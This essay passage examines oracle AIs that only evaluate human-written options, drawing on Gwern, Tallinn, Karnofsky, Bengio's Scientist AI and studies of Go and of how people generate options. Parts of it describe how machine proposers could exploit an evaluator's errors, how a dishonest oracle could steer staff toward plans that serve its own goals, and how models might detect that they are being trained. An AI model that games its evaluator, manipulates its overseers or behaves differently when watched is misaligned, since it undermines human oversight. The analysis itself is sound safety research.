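Suppose they add this option to the menu: "Spend €2 million on making the roads around schools safer, starting in March 2027." It has a budget and a date, but its effects depend on whether the money buys crossings, wardens or cameras, so the oracle has to assume how the money will be spent. If it assumes the best possible use, it has designed a programme that nobody on the council has seen. The option gets an excellent forecast and the council adopts it, but the staff don't know which programme the forecast assumed and have to ask. Tallinn warned of ambiguity like this when he wrote that someone using an oracle to gain power could accidentally destroy the world.

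The oracle could instead forecast how the city's own staff would probably spend the money. Humans would still design the plan, but the forecast will be vague because it has to cover both good and bad uses. Under a stricter rule, the oracle would return the option as incomplete. Redrafting takes time, and if the oracle names the missing detail, the staff learn which detail matters. The rule would also be unfair to large plans. A ten-year transport strategy has to leave some decisions open because they depend on what happens in the meantime, so the rule would push the council towards small, rigid projects.

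Explanations cause a different problem, because they can point people to a new option that the oracle never proposed. Suppose the junction plan gets a disappointing forecast and an engineer asks why. The oracle answers that most of the remaining deaths would happen at unlit pedestrian crossings on the ring road, which the plan doesn't change. Everyone in the room now knows to light the crossings.

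The council could prevent this by accepting numbers without reasons, but it would then struggle to spot a bad forecast, and its staff would learn nothing about their own roads. Karnofsky was relying on explanations to make his tool safe, since its display would let the user examine a plan's likely effects in detail. Yudkowsky doubted that explanations could provide that safety. He wrote that the true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. As a compromise, the oracle could give reasons only after the council has voted. The lighting would then have to wait for next year's budget, and some people would die in the meantime.

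For a city, this leak seems well worth allowing. An engineer who hears about unlit crossings can check the lights herself, and she fully understands the resulting option. The case for blocking it is stronger when the reason is something like "the vaccine fails because the virus binds at a site it doesn't cover". The people who would have to check the implied fix may not be able to, and the same information could help someone build a worse virus.

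A request for a plan can also be phrased as a forecast. If someone asks "What plan will the road safety committee adopt next March?", the honest answer is the text of a plan that does not exist yet. The oracle is predicting what people will write as long as the committee never sees the answer. But if members read it, they may adopt it, and the machine would then have written their plan.

To close this route, the council could accept only questions that ask how likely each outcome on a fixed list would be if the city adopted an exact text. No outcome on the list could be a plan, a design or a piece of writing. The rule is easy to enforce, but it excludes many useful questions, because people often need to know what others will come up with. A police force wants to know how smugglers will respond to a new scanner, and a health ministry wants to know what a drug company will develop next. In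 either case, a forecast detailed enough to be useful is also a design. The council could keep such answers from the people whose plans the oracle is predicting, but the police would still have a description of a better way to smuggle.

All these rules govern what goes into the oracle and what comes out. But Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that a capable tool may contain search and planning processes that arrive at dangerous intermediate goals while it works out an answer.

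### Pressure to drop the human proposer

The restriction has drawbacks, and anyone who ignores it avoids them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that AIs limited to giving information will therefore lose to AIs that act.

Part of the argument is about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step used to take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. In the evaluate-only design, the slow step is drafting the options. If the staff need nine days to write them and the oracle needs one day to forecast them, an instant oracle would cut the total from ten days to nine, while a machine that wrote the options instantly would cut it to one. As the oracle gets faster, people account for more of the remaining delay.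 Tallinn similarly predicted in 2011 that groups with competing oracles would try to minimise the time their machines spent waiting for humans.

Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, describes a shrinking human role. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders, which is close to an evaluate-only arrangement. By the early 2000s the programs were playing most of the game, and people contributed by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

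Chess is a hard case for human proposers because the rules supply a complete list of legal moves and a program can examine them all. Road safety has no such list. Still, the history of chess shows that having humans propose options for a program to evaluate can stop making sense within about ten years of working well.

Gwern also argues that agents are more capable than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose only to answer. It can also decide which data to collect and which experiments to run, so it learns faster. Gwern's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. This objection is weaker against an evaluate-only oracle than against tools in general, because the restriction applies to what the oracle may tell the council. Its developers could still train it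 by letting it act in simulated cities.

Several replies to Gwern depend on the point that market pressure isn't equally strong everywhere. Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. A forum commenter who works in high-frequency trading agreed that merely giving advice is too restrictive, but pointed out that trading programs, among the most autonomous AIs in use, operate under very tight limits, so an AI can do much more than advise without being free to do anything. Karnofsky replied to the argument from competition that anyone who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution. He concluded that the remedy was security against such people, and that research on making agents friendly would not help because those people wouldn't use it.

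Gwern's broad prediction has turned out to be right. Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to run as a tool by default, because almost all software did. Yudkowsky objected at the time that most software acts without anyone's approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

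The oracle might, in effect, recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a planning tool can find may be to use the tool as an agent, since the tool is its owner's most capable resource. An evaluate-only oracle can't propose this, but a member of the council's staff could easily add "let the oracle control the traffic lights" to the menu, and an honest forecast might put it well ahead of the other options.

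A city is probably more tempted by better options than by faster drafting, because its decisions take months anyway and nine days of drafting make little difference. In the bell-curve model, the best of three human plans saves 5.7 lives a year. If a neighbouring city lets a machine write a thousand plans of the same general quality, its best one saves 10.5. A council that kept to human-written options would have to justify nearly five more deaths a year by pointing to a danger that its neighbour had not yet run into.

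## Scientist AI and the difference between human and machine proposers

A city that lets a machine write a thousand plans needs a reliable way to judge them. Scientist AI is a design for an evaluator that could judge plans from people or from other AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and twelve colleagues proposed it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

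### How it would make forecasts

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories.

Suppose two theories about drivers fit the city's records equally well. Under one, drivers obey the lower limit, and the speed plan has a 90 per cent chance of keeping deaths below 30. Under the other, many drivers switch to the main roads, where crashes are worse, and the chance is 60 per cent. Scientist AI would average the two and answer 75 per cent. A system that had settled on one theory would answer 90 or 60, with more confidence than the records justify.

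The system is also designed to have no goals of its own. Today's chatbots learn by imitating people, who have goals, and then by earning approval for their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that both steps can produce unintended goals, and they propose a training method that would avoid them.

To prevent imitation, software would label every record in the training data as either a fact, such as a measured speed, or somebody's statement. If a consultant writes that her junctions halve deaths, the data would record only that she wrote it, and the system would have to estimate whether it is true. This would be useful to a council, since proposals usually come with their authors' claims about them.

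To avoid rewarding approval, developers would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. That would remove the incentive to misreport that Hudson found in a lone forecaster. Scientist AI would get no score when the 2028 death count came in, although the count could go into the data for a later version. Developers also couldn't try several versions in the real world and keep the most accurate, because that might favour a version whose forecasts had made the world easier to predict. This is a sacrifice, because most people would choose a forecaster by its track record.

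### Questions from researchers and actions from other AIs

When a researcher asks how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour, Scientist AI works as an evaluate-only oracle, because the researcher chose the drug and the system replies with a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the system might assign a probability of 0.05.

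Bengio also wants the system to check an action that another AI proposes. In that case, it evaluates a single option, written by a machine. People write a rule about what counts as harm. The system considers the plausible readings of that rule, estimates the chance that the action would break at least one of them, and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

Scientist AI would check its own answers in much the same way. In an example from LawZero, someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but returns no prediction because it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. A plain evaluate-only oracle has no such check, so it would forecast the results of a defence ministry's first strike as readily as those of a junction plan.

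Withholding an answer is the cautious choice only if doing nothing is safe. It might not be safe for a hospital that needs a forecast during an outbreak, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. They also leave the definition of harm to people. They write that a definition able to withstand a powerful system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Their own definition can be rougher because nobody trains the forecaster to bring about or avoid what it describes.

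### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published a detailed argument for Scientist AI, but its papers and announcements report no results from a working system. Be Giant's November 2026 feature *How to keep AI in check?* says that researchers are still building the system and that philanthropists have backed LawZero with $40 million. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that people at LawZero hope to add its method to models from companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

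The only experiments on LawZero's research page used existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance during training, so a model might be able to recognise when it is being trained. That matters for any safety argument that assumes a model behaves the same way in training and in use, but the experiments don't show whether Scientist AI would work.

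The main result so far is a theorem by Bengio and colleagues that puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system by bad luck. They call a trained system dangerous if its answers, even after the check for harm, would raise the risk of some chosen disaster above a set limit. The chance of getting such a system is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous systems among untrained, randomly initialised systems with about the same error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

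Those two figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are: a disaster would require many errors that fit together, and nothing in training rewards such a pattern. It proposes a test in which researchers train many systems from random starting points and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

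LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that contain the forecaster. Honest mistakes become more serious when someone chooses an option because its forecast is high.

### Why the best forecast is usually too good

In the bell-curve model of long menus, the oracle's forecasts were perfect. Suppose instead that each forecast contains an error that is independent of the plan's quality and, like quality, follows a standard normal distribution. A forecast is the sum of quality and error, so forecasts have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

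The council asks about ten plans and adopts the one with the highest forecast. If forecasts were perfect, that plan's quality would average 1.54. With errors, the highest forecast averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Half of the variation in forecasts comes from quality and half from error, so the adopted plan's true quality averages half its forecast, or about 1.09.

The other half is luck. The oracle is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it, but the council tends to pick one that the oracle has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it can happen even when the forecaster is completely honest. Here is its effect on the city's road plans, with the same average and spread as before.

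| Plans on the menu | Lives saved each year, according to the winner's forecast | Lives it actually saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 8.6 |

As the list grows, the forecasts become more misleading, but the results keep improving. If a machine wrote a thousand plans of the same general quality as the staff's, without seeing any forecasts, the city would save about three more lives a year than with five plans from its staff. Random errors alone are therefore a poor reason to insist on human proposers.

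An oracle with an accurate estimate of how large its errors are could also correct for them. In this model it would halve every forecast, and the plan with the highest forecast out of ten would then have a forecast of 1.09, which is right on average. Scientist AI's averaging over theories should make this kind of correction. The council would no longer be disappointed, but its plan would still be worth 1.09, compared with 1.54 if the forecasts were perfect.

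### Proposers that search for high forecasts

The curse gets worse when the proposer can learn from the forecasts. Suppose a machine takes one plan of average quality and writes 1,000 versions of it that differ only in details irrelevant to safety. If the oracle's error varies independently from version to version, the highest forecast will be about 3.24, but the plan will still be worth 0. The council would normally choose it over the winner of the ordinary ten, which has a forecast of 2.18.

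Halving the forecasts doesn't solve this, because 1.62 is still higher than 1.09. The correction assumes that half of the variation in forecasts comes from quality, but among the machine's 1,000 versions, all of it comes from error.

Bengio and colleagues would penalise their system in training for giving inconsistent answers to different wordings of the same question, which should remove the crudest errors of this kind. But an oracle can also be consistently wrong. Suppose it overestimates the benefit of painted road markings because the cities in its data repainted their roads when they rebuilt their junctions. Staff who write five plans might include markings in one of them, whereas a machine that has learned from thousands of forecasts would put markings in every plan, even if nobody had told it to deceive the council.

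A wide search also finds plans unlike anything in the data, and the oracle's forecasts for those are likely to be less reliable. If the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the plan with the highest forecast out of ten would have an average forecast of 4.87 and an average true quality of 0.49. If a menu mixed familiar and unfamiliar plans, the unfamiliar ones would rank first too often because their errors are larger. Plans from the city's staff mostly resemble what other cities have tried, so the oracle can forecast them better, though that resemblance also limits how good they can be.

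Human authorship gives much less protection if the staff spend months redrafting their plans to raise the forecasts. They are then doing the same search as the machine, only more slowly, and they too will end up with road markings in every plan. Human proposers offer the most protection when they write a short menu of plans and finish it before seeing a forecast.

A council that wants machine-written plans could check the winner with a second forecaster. If the second forecaster's errors are unrelated to the first's, its forecasts will average 1.09 for the winner of ten and 0 for the machine's worthless plan. This check takes few resources and is worth doing, but two systems that learned from the same data would probably both overrate road markings.

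The theorem about training offers little reassurance here. It concerns a forecaster whose errors happen to combine in a way that allows a disaster, and Bengio and colleagues leave hostile questions out of its scope. A proposer that searches for high forecasts can select errors that combine this way, so the combination no longer has to arise by chance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would require the checking system to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and suggests that stronger guarantees would also need limits on how people design that AI.

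### Theories and experiments from the machine

Scientist AI uses a machine to generate some proposals instead of leaving them all to people. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator whose output is judged by a neutral estimator. For a hard question in mathematics, the generator might suggest the outline of a proof, and the estimator would judge how likely each step is to be true. The system therefore both proposes and evaluates, though from outside it appears only to answer questions.

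Theories and proof outlines are not options, because they describe how things are and people must still decide what to do. They can suggest options, though, as an explanation about unlit crossings would. Experiments are more clearly options because they are actions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate network that suggests experiments for people to carry out, favouring those likely to settle which theory is right. Suppose Scientist AI has two equally likely theories about deaths on the ring road, that poor lighting causes them and that drunk driving does. An experiment certain to show which is correct would provide one bit of information, while one that would come out the same under both theories would provide none. Lighting half the crossings for a year might provide nearly the full bit, so the network would be likely to suggest it. A machine would then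 have given the council the option its staff had missed.

The network would learn which experiments to suggest in several steps:

1. It proposes an experiment.
2. Scientist AI draws a theory at random, with better-supported theories more likely to come up, and simulates a result.
3. From many such simulations, another network learns to estimate how informative an experiment will be.
4. The proposing network trains on those estimates, so that it suggests experiments with high estimates more often.

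Because this machine proposer learns from an evaluator's scores, it will probably find some experiments whose value the evaluator overestimates. The consequences should usually be mild, because the network doesn't always choose the experiment with the highest estimate and an uninformative experiment mostly wastes time and money. For dangerous experiments, the paper proposes using Scientist AI as a check before anyone carries them out.

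Researchers could leave this network out and design every experiment themselves. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that an AI barred from exploring would always lag behind its rivals, because observation alone rarely reveals what causes what. For example, well-lit districts might have fewer deaths because they are richer. This is a fair point about observation, but the system could also learn from experiments that other people have run. The results of a drug trial are just as informative to a system that didn't run it. But the system would lose the chance to choose the next experiment, which matters most in fields where people have run few.

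### Putting the answers in a loop

Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky's forecaster also applies to Scientist AI. A short program could query either system for what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, take that action, add the result to its next query, and repeat. The program and the system together would be an agent, even though the system itself had no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes this and warns that a user could build such an agent by accident.

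The paper also concedes that just asking for a plan could bring back some of the danger. Choosing plans that are very likely to reach a goal resembles training an agent to maximise a reward. If the goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans most likely to succeed may exploit a gap in the rules.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the agent's goal would be written in ordinary code outside the forecaster, where people could read it. The forecaster would keep no memory between questions, and it could check each action before the program carried it out. They never claimed that the design would stop someone from deliberately building an agent. To prevent that, the 2025 paper relies on security, laws and treaties as well as technical checks.

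The reply is convincing about hidden goals. A council that read the program's code could confirm that its goal was to reduce road deaths. But the council couldn't learn from the code which plan the program would find, and closing every road would satisfy that goal. The program would also find more of the forecaster's mistakes as it tried more plans, and the same forecaster would be checking its actions for harm.

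LawZero says it is now researching agents built around Scientist AI. In those systems, a machine would propose the actions and the forecaster would check them. Under the evaluate-only rule, a person would have to write every action first, which would cause the delays Gwern described.

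## Go and option-listing experiments: what people leave out

A council that insists on human-written plans can see how long its staff take to write them, but it has trouble judging how much it loses by missing the plans that never occurred to them. The board game Go offers one way to measure that loss, because programs now play it far better than people and can compare each human move with a stronger one. Psychologists have measured it more directly by asking people to list options and counting the good ones they missed.

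### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, writes on Google Arts & Culture that the program's 37th move in the second game went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

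AlphaGo contains both a proposer and an evaluator. Google DeepMind, which built the program, says one neural network selects moves and another predicts who will win. The selecting network first learned from thousands of expert games, so it gave little weight to moves that experts wouldn't play. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the forecasts for move 37 must have been very good to outweigh the low probability the selecting network gave it.

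Suppose people had listed the moves and AlphaGo had only forecast the results. If each player suggested one move, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of suggesting move 37, it would take about 7,000 players to have an even chance of including it. The real number may be smaller, because people can list a move they would never play. AlphaGo's makers, in a statement reprinted on History of Information, mention solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". If training is the obstacle, a council can deliberately add ideas that its staff would normally dismiss, since an extra forecast takes little work, but this doesn't help with ideas that never occur to anyone.

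In Go, as in chess, people could avoid missing a good move by listing every legal one. Only about 325 points were empty when AlphaGo played move 37, so someone with no talent for the game could have asked for a forecast of each option.

### How professional play changed

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose its own move and estimated how often that move and the professional's would each lead to a win. The professional's score is 100 minus the difference, so if KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the professional's 52, the professional scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the point at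 which each game first departed from every earlier game in the collection.

Move quality barely rose for 66 years, then began to climb sharply in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from previously recorded games sooner. Before the programs arrived, a novel move scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one, on average. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, which left novel moves only 0.1 points behind.

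Experts who have worked on a problem for decades may still be missing good options. Go players had worked on theirs for much longer and were still missing good moves. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that not a single human "has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) recounts that a few months later, a newer version that had never seen a human game beat the one Ke Jie had played 89–11.

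Shin and colleagues compare play before and after the programs arrived, so they can't rule out the effects of other changes around 2016, and they leave the question of cause open. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play stayed flat until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, although their peers did. Army life may have held them back in other ways, but the timing of the improvement and the contrast between the two groups make the programs the likely cause.

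The professionals also did more than memorise. Shin and colleagues found that their moves had improved even after excluding the 40 per cent or so that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that stage almost every game is new. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record hardly changed the rise in novelty, so most of the new sequences were not simply copied from programs.

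These results suggest that people can write better menus with a machine's help, but they give less support to the evaluate-only rule, because a Go program shows players the moves it rates highest as well as evaluating theirs. Nobody knows how much players would have improved if they had seen only win rates for their own moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human decisions, which counts against having a council accept numbers without reasons.

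Researchers are now trying to teach people such ideas deliberately. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats move 37 as an example of knowledge only machines have, and looks for more in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. A council's staff could take such lessons and then write their own plans, though some of the ideas would come from a machine. Everyone might also take the same lessons. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a program.

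### How many good options people list

Most decisions have no equivalent of KataGo for scoring answers, so psychologists have had to build their own standard. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes asking students to write down every idea they had for solving the parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, and other people rated how useful each idea would be, with the best scoring 100. The research also led to a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

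A typical student listed about 11 ideas. Two or three of these scored above 45, which made them serious candidates. The pooled list had 25 ideas that good. Nearly two-thirds of the students proposed a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was then discussing. Only 7 per cent proposed improving the campus transit services, the idea with the highest score. The researchers repeated the experiment and offered some students up to a dollar for each idea, depending on its quality, but those students did no better than the others.

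The cut-off of 45 was arbitrary, although Gettys expected other cut-offs to lead to similar conclusions. Nobody tried the ideas to see whether they worked. But the pooled list probably understates what people missed, since it contains only ideas that at least one student had.

Better forecasts don't make up for a poor list of options. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, point out that even experts who are excellent at judging options can do no better than the best option they have listed.

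### Why nobody notices the gap

In the repeat experiment, students also estimated how many good ideas they had failed to think of. The typical estimate was about three, but the true number was more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients can have without feeling ill. He suggests that people judge how many ideas remain by searching their memory, and that this search misses ideas for the same reason they didn't think of them earlier.

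Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people also overlook what is missing when they read a list instead of writing one. They showed mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, such as a faulty fuel system or vandalism, and asked them to divide 100 failures among the branches. Other mechanics saw the diagram with three main branches missing. They should have added all the failures from those branches to "all other problems", but they added only about half. In a later test, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject adjusted more, but still not fully.

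A table of conditional forecasts gives the council even less warning, because it has no row for "all other plans". Each row adds up to 100 per cent whether the menu has three plans or three hundred, and every number can be right even when a much better plan is missing. The staff will probably look for other plans if all the forecasts are terrible, but a respectable forecast, like the speed plan's 75 per cent chance of keeping deaths below 30, gives them no reason to.

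The council could ask about the gap directly: "How likely is it that some plan within this budget would have at least a 90 per cent chance of keeping deaths below 30?" The answer is a single percentage, which carries less than 7 bits and doesn't describe a plan. But to answer well, the oracle would have to search for plans itself, and a dishonest oracle could use its answers to keep the staff redrafting until they wrote a plan that served its own goals. This seems a reasonable risk for a city, because the answer could warn the staff that they had missed a good plan, and the students had no such warning.

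People forget aims as well as actions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students what mattered to them in an important personal decision, then showed them a master list of possible aims and asked which were relevant. In all three studies, the students had thought of fewer than half of the aims they later marked as relevant.

| Decision | Relevant aims ticked | Aims they had thought of themselves |
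|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school (62 students) | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| Choice of business school (70 executives) | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Choice of summer internship (28 students) | 14.8 | 6.8 |

People tend to tick sensible aims when shown a long list of them, so the counts alone may exaggerate how many they had missed. But the internship students later rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, close to the 7.4 they gave their own, and gave only 2.9 to a decoy the researchers had added. Among the executives, 35 per cent had not listed the aim they later ranked first. Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that people made worse decisions as a result.

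So if a council forgets serious injuries, its forecasts will leave them out, and its staff also won't look for plans that would prevent them.

### Too few options, or all of one kind

Even a long menu can be narrow, as when all ten plans are variations on speed limits. In the bell-curve model, suppose half of the variation in quality lies between kinds of plan and half within each kind, and the forecasts are perfect. The best of ten plans of different kinds then saves 7.1 lives a year on average, compared with 6.2 for the best of ten plans of a single kind chosen without knowing which kind is best. The staff would need about 40 plans of that one kind to do as well as with ten varied ones.

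More time mostly makes a list of options longer without adding many new kinds. Gettys sorted the parking ideas into six kinds, such as building new spaces and using existing ones better. Students who came back for a second session added less than one new kind on average. In one experiment, about four-fifths of their new ideas were about building more parking or using other transport. The internship students had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed half of their aims.

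Adding people can increase both the number and variety of options if they work separately. Based on the students' figures, one person lists about 1.2 of the ten best parking ideas, and ten people working apart would together list about five. Pairs who talked face to face did no better than one person alone. Pairs who exchanged ideas by computer, each believing the other's ideas came from an AI program, produced 41 per cent more ideas than pairs who worked apart, but most of the extra ideas were minor elaborations. Pooling ideas also works less well when people have similar training, as the staff of one road department usually do.

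Broad hints increased variety more than specific examples did. Students who said they had run out of ideas added an average of 1.7 kinds of ideas when the researchers suggested general strategies, such as finding more parking without building any, but only 0.5 when they gave specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together. Students seemed to treat an example as one more idea rather than a sign that others like it existed.

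What people leave out also depends on who does the listing. Asked how to house a penniless friend, graduate students in psychology came up with 5.0 of six kinds of solution on average, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates, although they had no special knowledge of housing. They also scored about twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects. Subject knowledge seems to help less. When university curriculum advisers had to list a student's possible majors from the courses taken, they included the right one about half the time, barely more often than students did.

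So a council worried that its list of options is too narrow could choose inventive people, have them work apart and give them headings to think under. If the oracle wrote the headings, it would be supplying part of the plans, but the council could take them just as well from other cities' reports. A computer can also help without inventing options. Gettys tested a program that stored suggestions, all written by other people, and displayed the relevant ones. With it, the chance that an adviser's list of majors included the right one rose from 51 to 60 per cent.

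### When people's own ideas are good enough

Counting missed options can overstate the loss, because the council may adopt only one plan. The idea that came most readily to the students, a multi-storey car park, scored 77.5, the second-highest score on the pooled list. Most students therefore missed more than 20 good ideas but still had an option about three-quarters as good as the best one known.

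Skilled people in familiar situations often do better than that. The psychologist Gary Klein found that the first move a good chess player thinks of is usually sound, and Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found much the same for handball players deciding where to pass. Morris and colleagues suggest that people keep rough values for actions based on how well they have worked before. People can then draw up a shortlist with little effort and save careful thought for choosing among the few options on it. But these values don't reflect whatever is unusual about the present case. A shortlist made this way should serve a road engineer well at an ordinary junction and badly in a city full of driverless cars. It would also leave out move 37, because players had learned from experience to avoid moves of that type.

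A missing option is also a smaller loss if people couldn't have judged it. Anybody can assess most of the parking ideas that students missed from a one-sentence description, but the experts watching Move 37 could not tell at first whether it was brilliant or a blunder. AlphaGo could play it safely because the worst possible result was a lost game. A council that adopted a road plan that it couldn't judge would be trusting the oracle's forecast with people's lives, and avoiding that kind of trust is a major reason for having people write the options. Better drafting can recover many of the ordinary ideas that staff miss, but the council would still go without the strange ones. In a field like Go, those may be the most valuable ideas a capable machine can add.

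## AI safety research in 2026: human ideas, machine ideas and machine judges

A Go program can score any move a person thinks of. Few other fields have an evaluator that good, but parts of AI safety research come close. Public tests exist for many of the ways a language model can misbehave, so a researcher with an idea for making a model less deceptive can train the model that way and measure the result the same day. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used such tests to compare ideas from experienced people with ideas from AI agents.

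### Thirty human ideas and a machine that tests its own

The study covered ten failures in small open models. They include deception (stating something the model knows to be false when someone puts pressure on it), sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised). For each failure, four AI agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five more agents, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated the same steps:

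1. Read the survey and a shared board showing every result so far.
2. Choose a training method and write it up before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects methods that use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Get a score from a separate program, post it on the board and start again.

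A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model gets 40 out of 100 and the trained one gets 70, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, combined so that a method scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The researchers also threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

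The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then trained the small models with each idea and scored the results the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each would cost $128, not counting the chips, while a person paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for a single idea. On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the stronger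 Opus 4.8. That data closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the finished Opus 4.8.

Some of these wins were over weak human ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to get ahead. The agents' methods also made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed only because the check was too coarse to detect a drop of that size.

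Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal between 60 and 71 per cent. Most of the difference between 20 and 85 per cent was therefore between the average human idea and the best one, so anyone able to pick the best of the six would have had most of the gain without any ideas from a machine.

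The two best deception methods were also similar. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as the target. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everyone. The human version concentrates on the questions where the model actually gives in to pressure. Its author described the training settings as "starting values to tune" but had no chance to tune them.

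### How much of the gap comes from testing

Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. They add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

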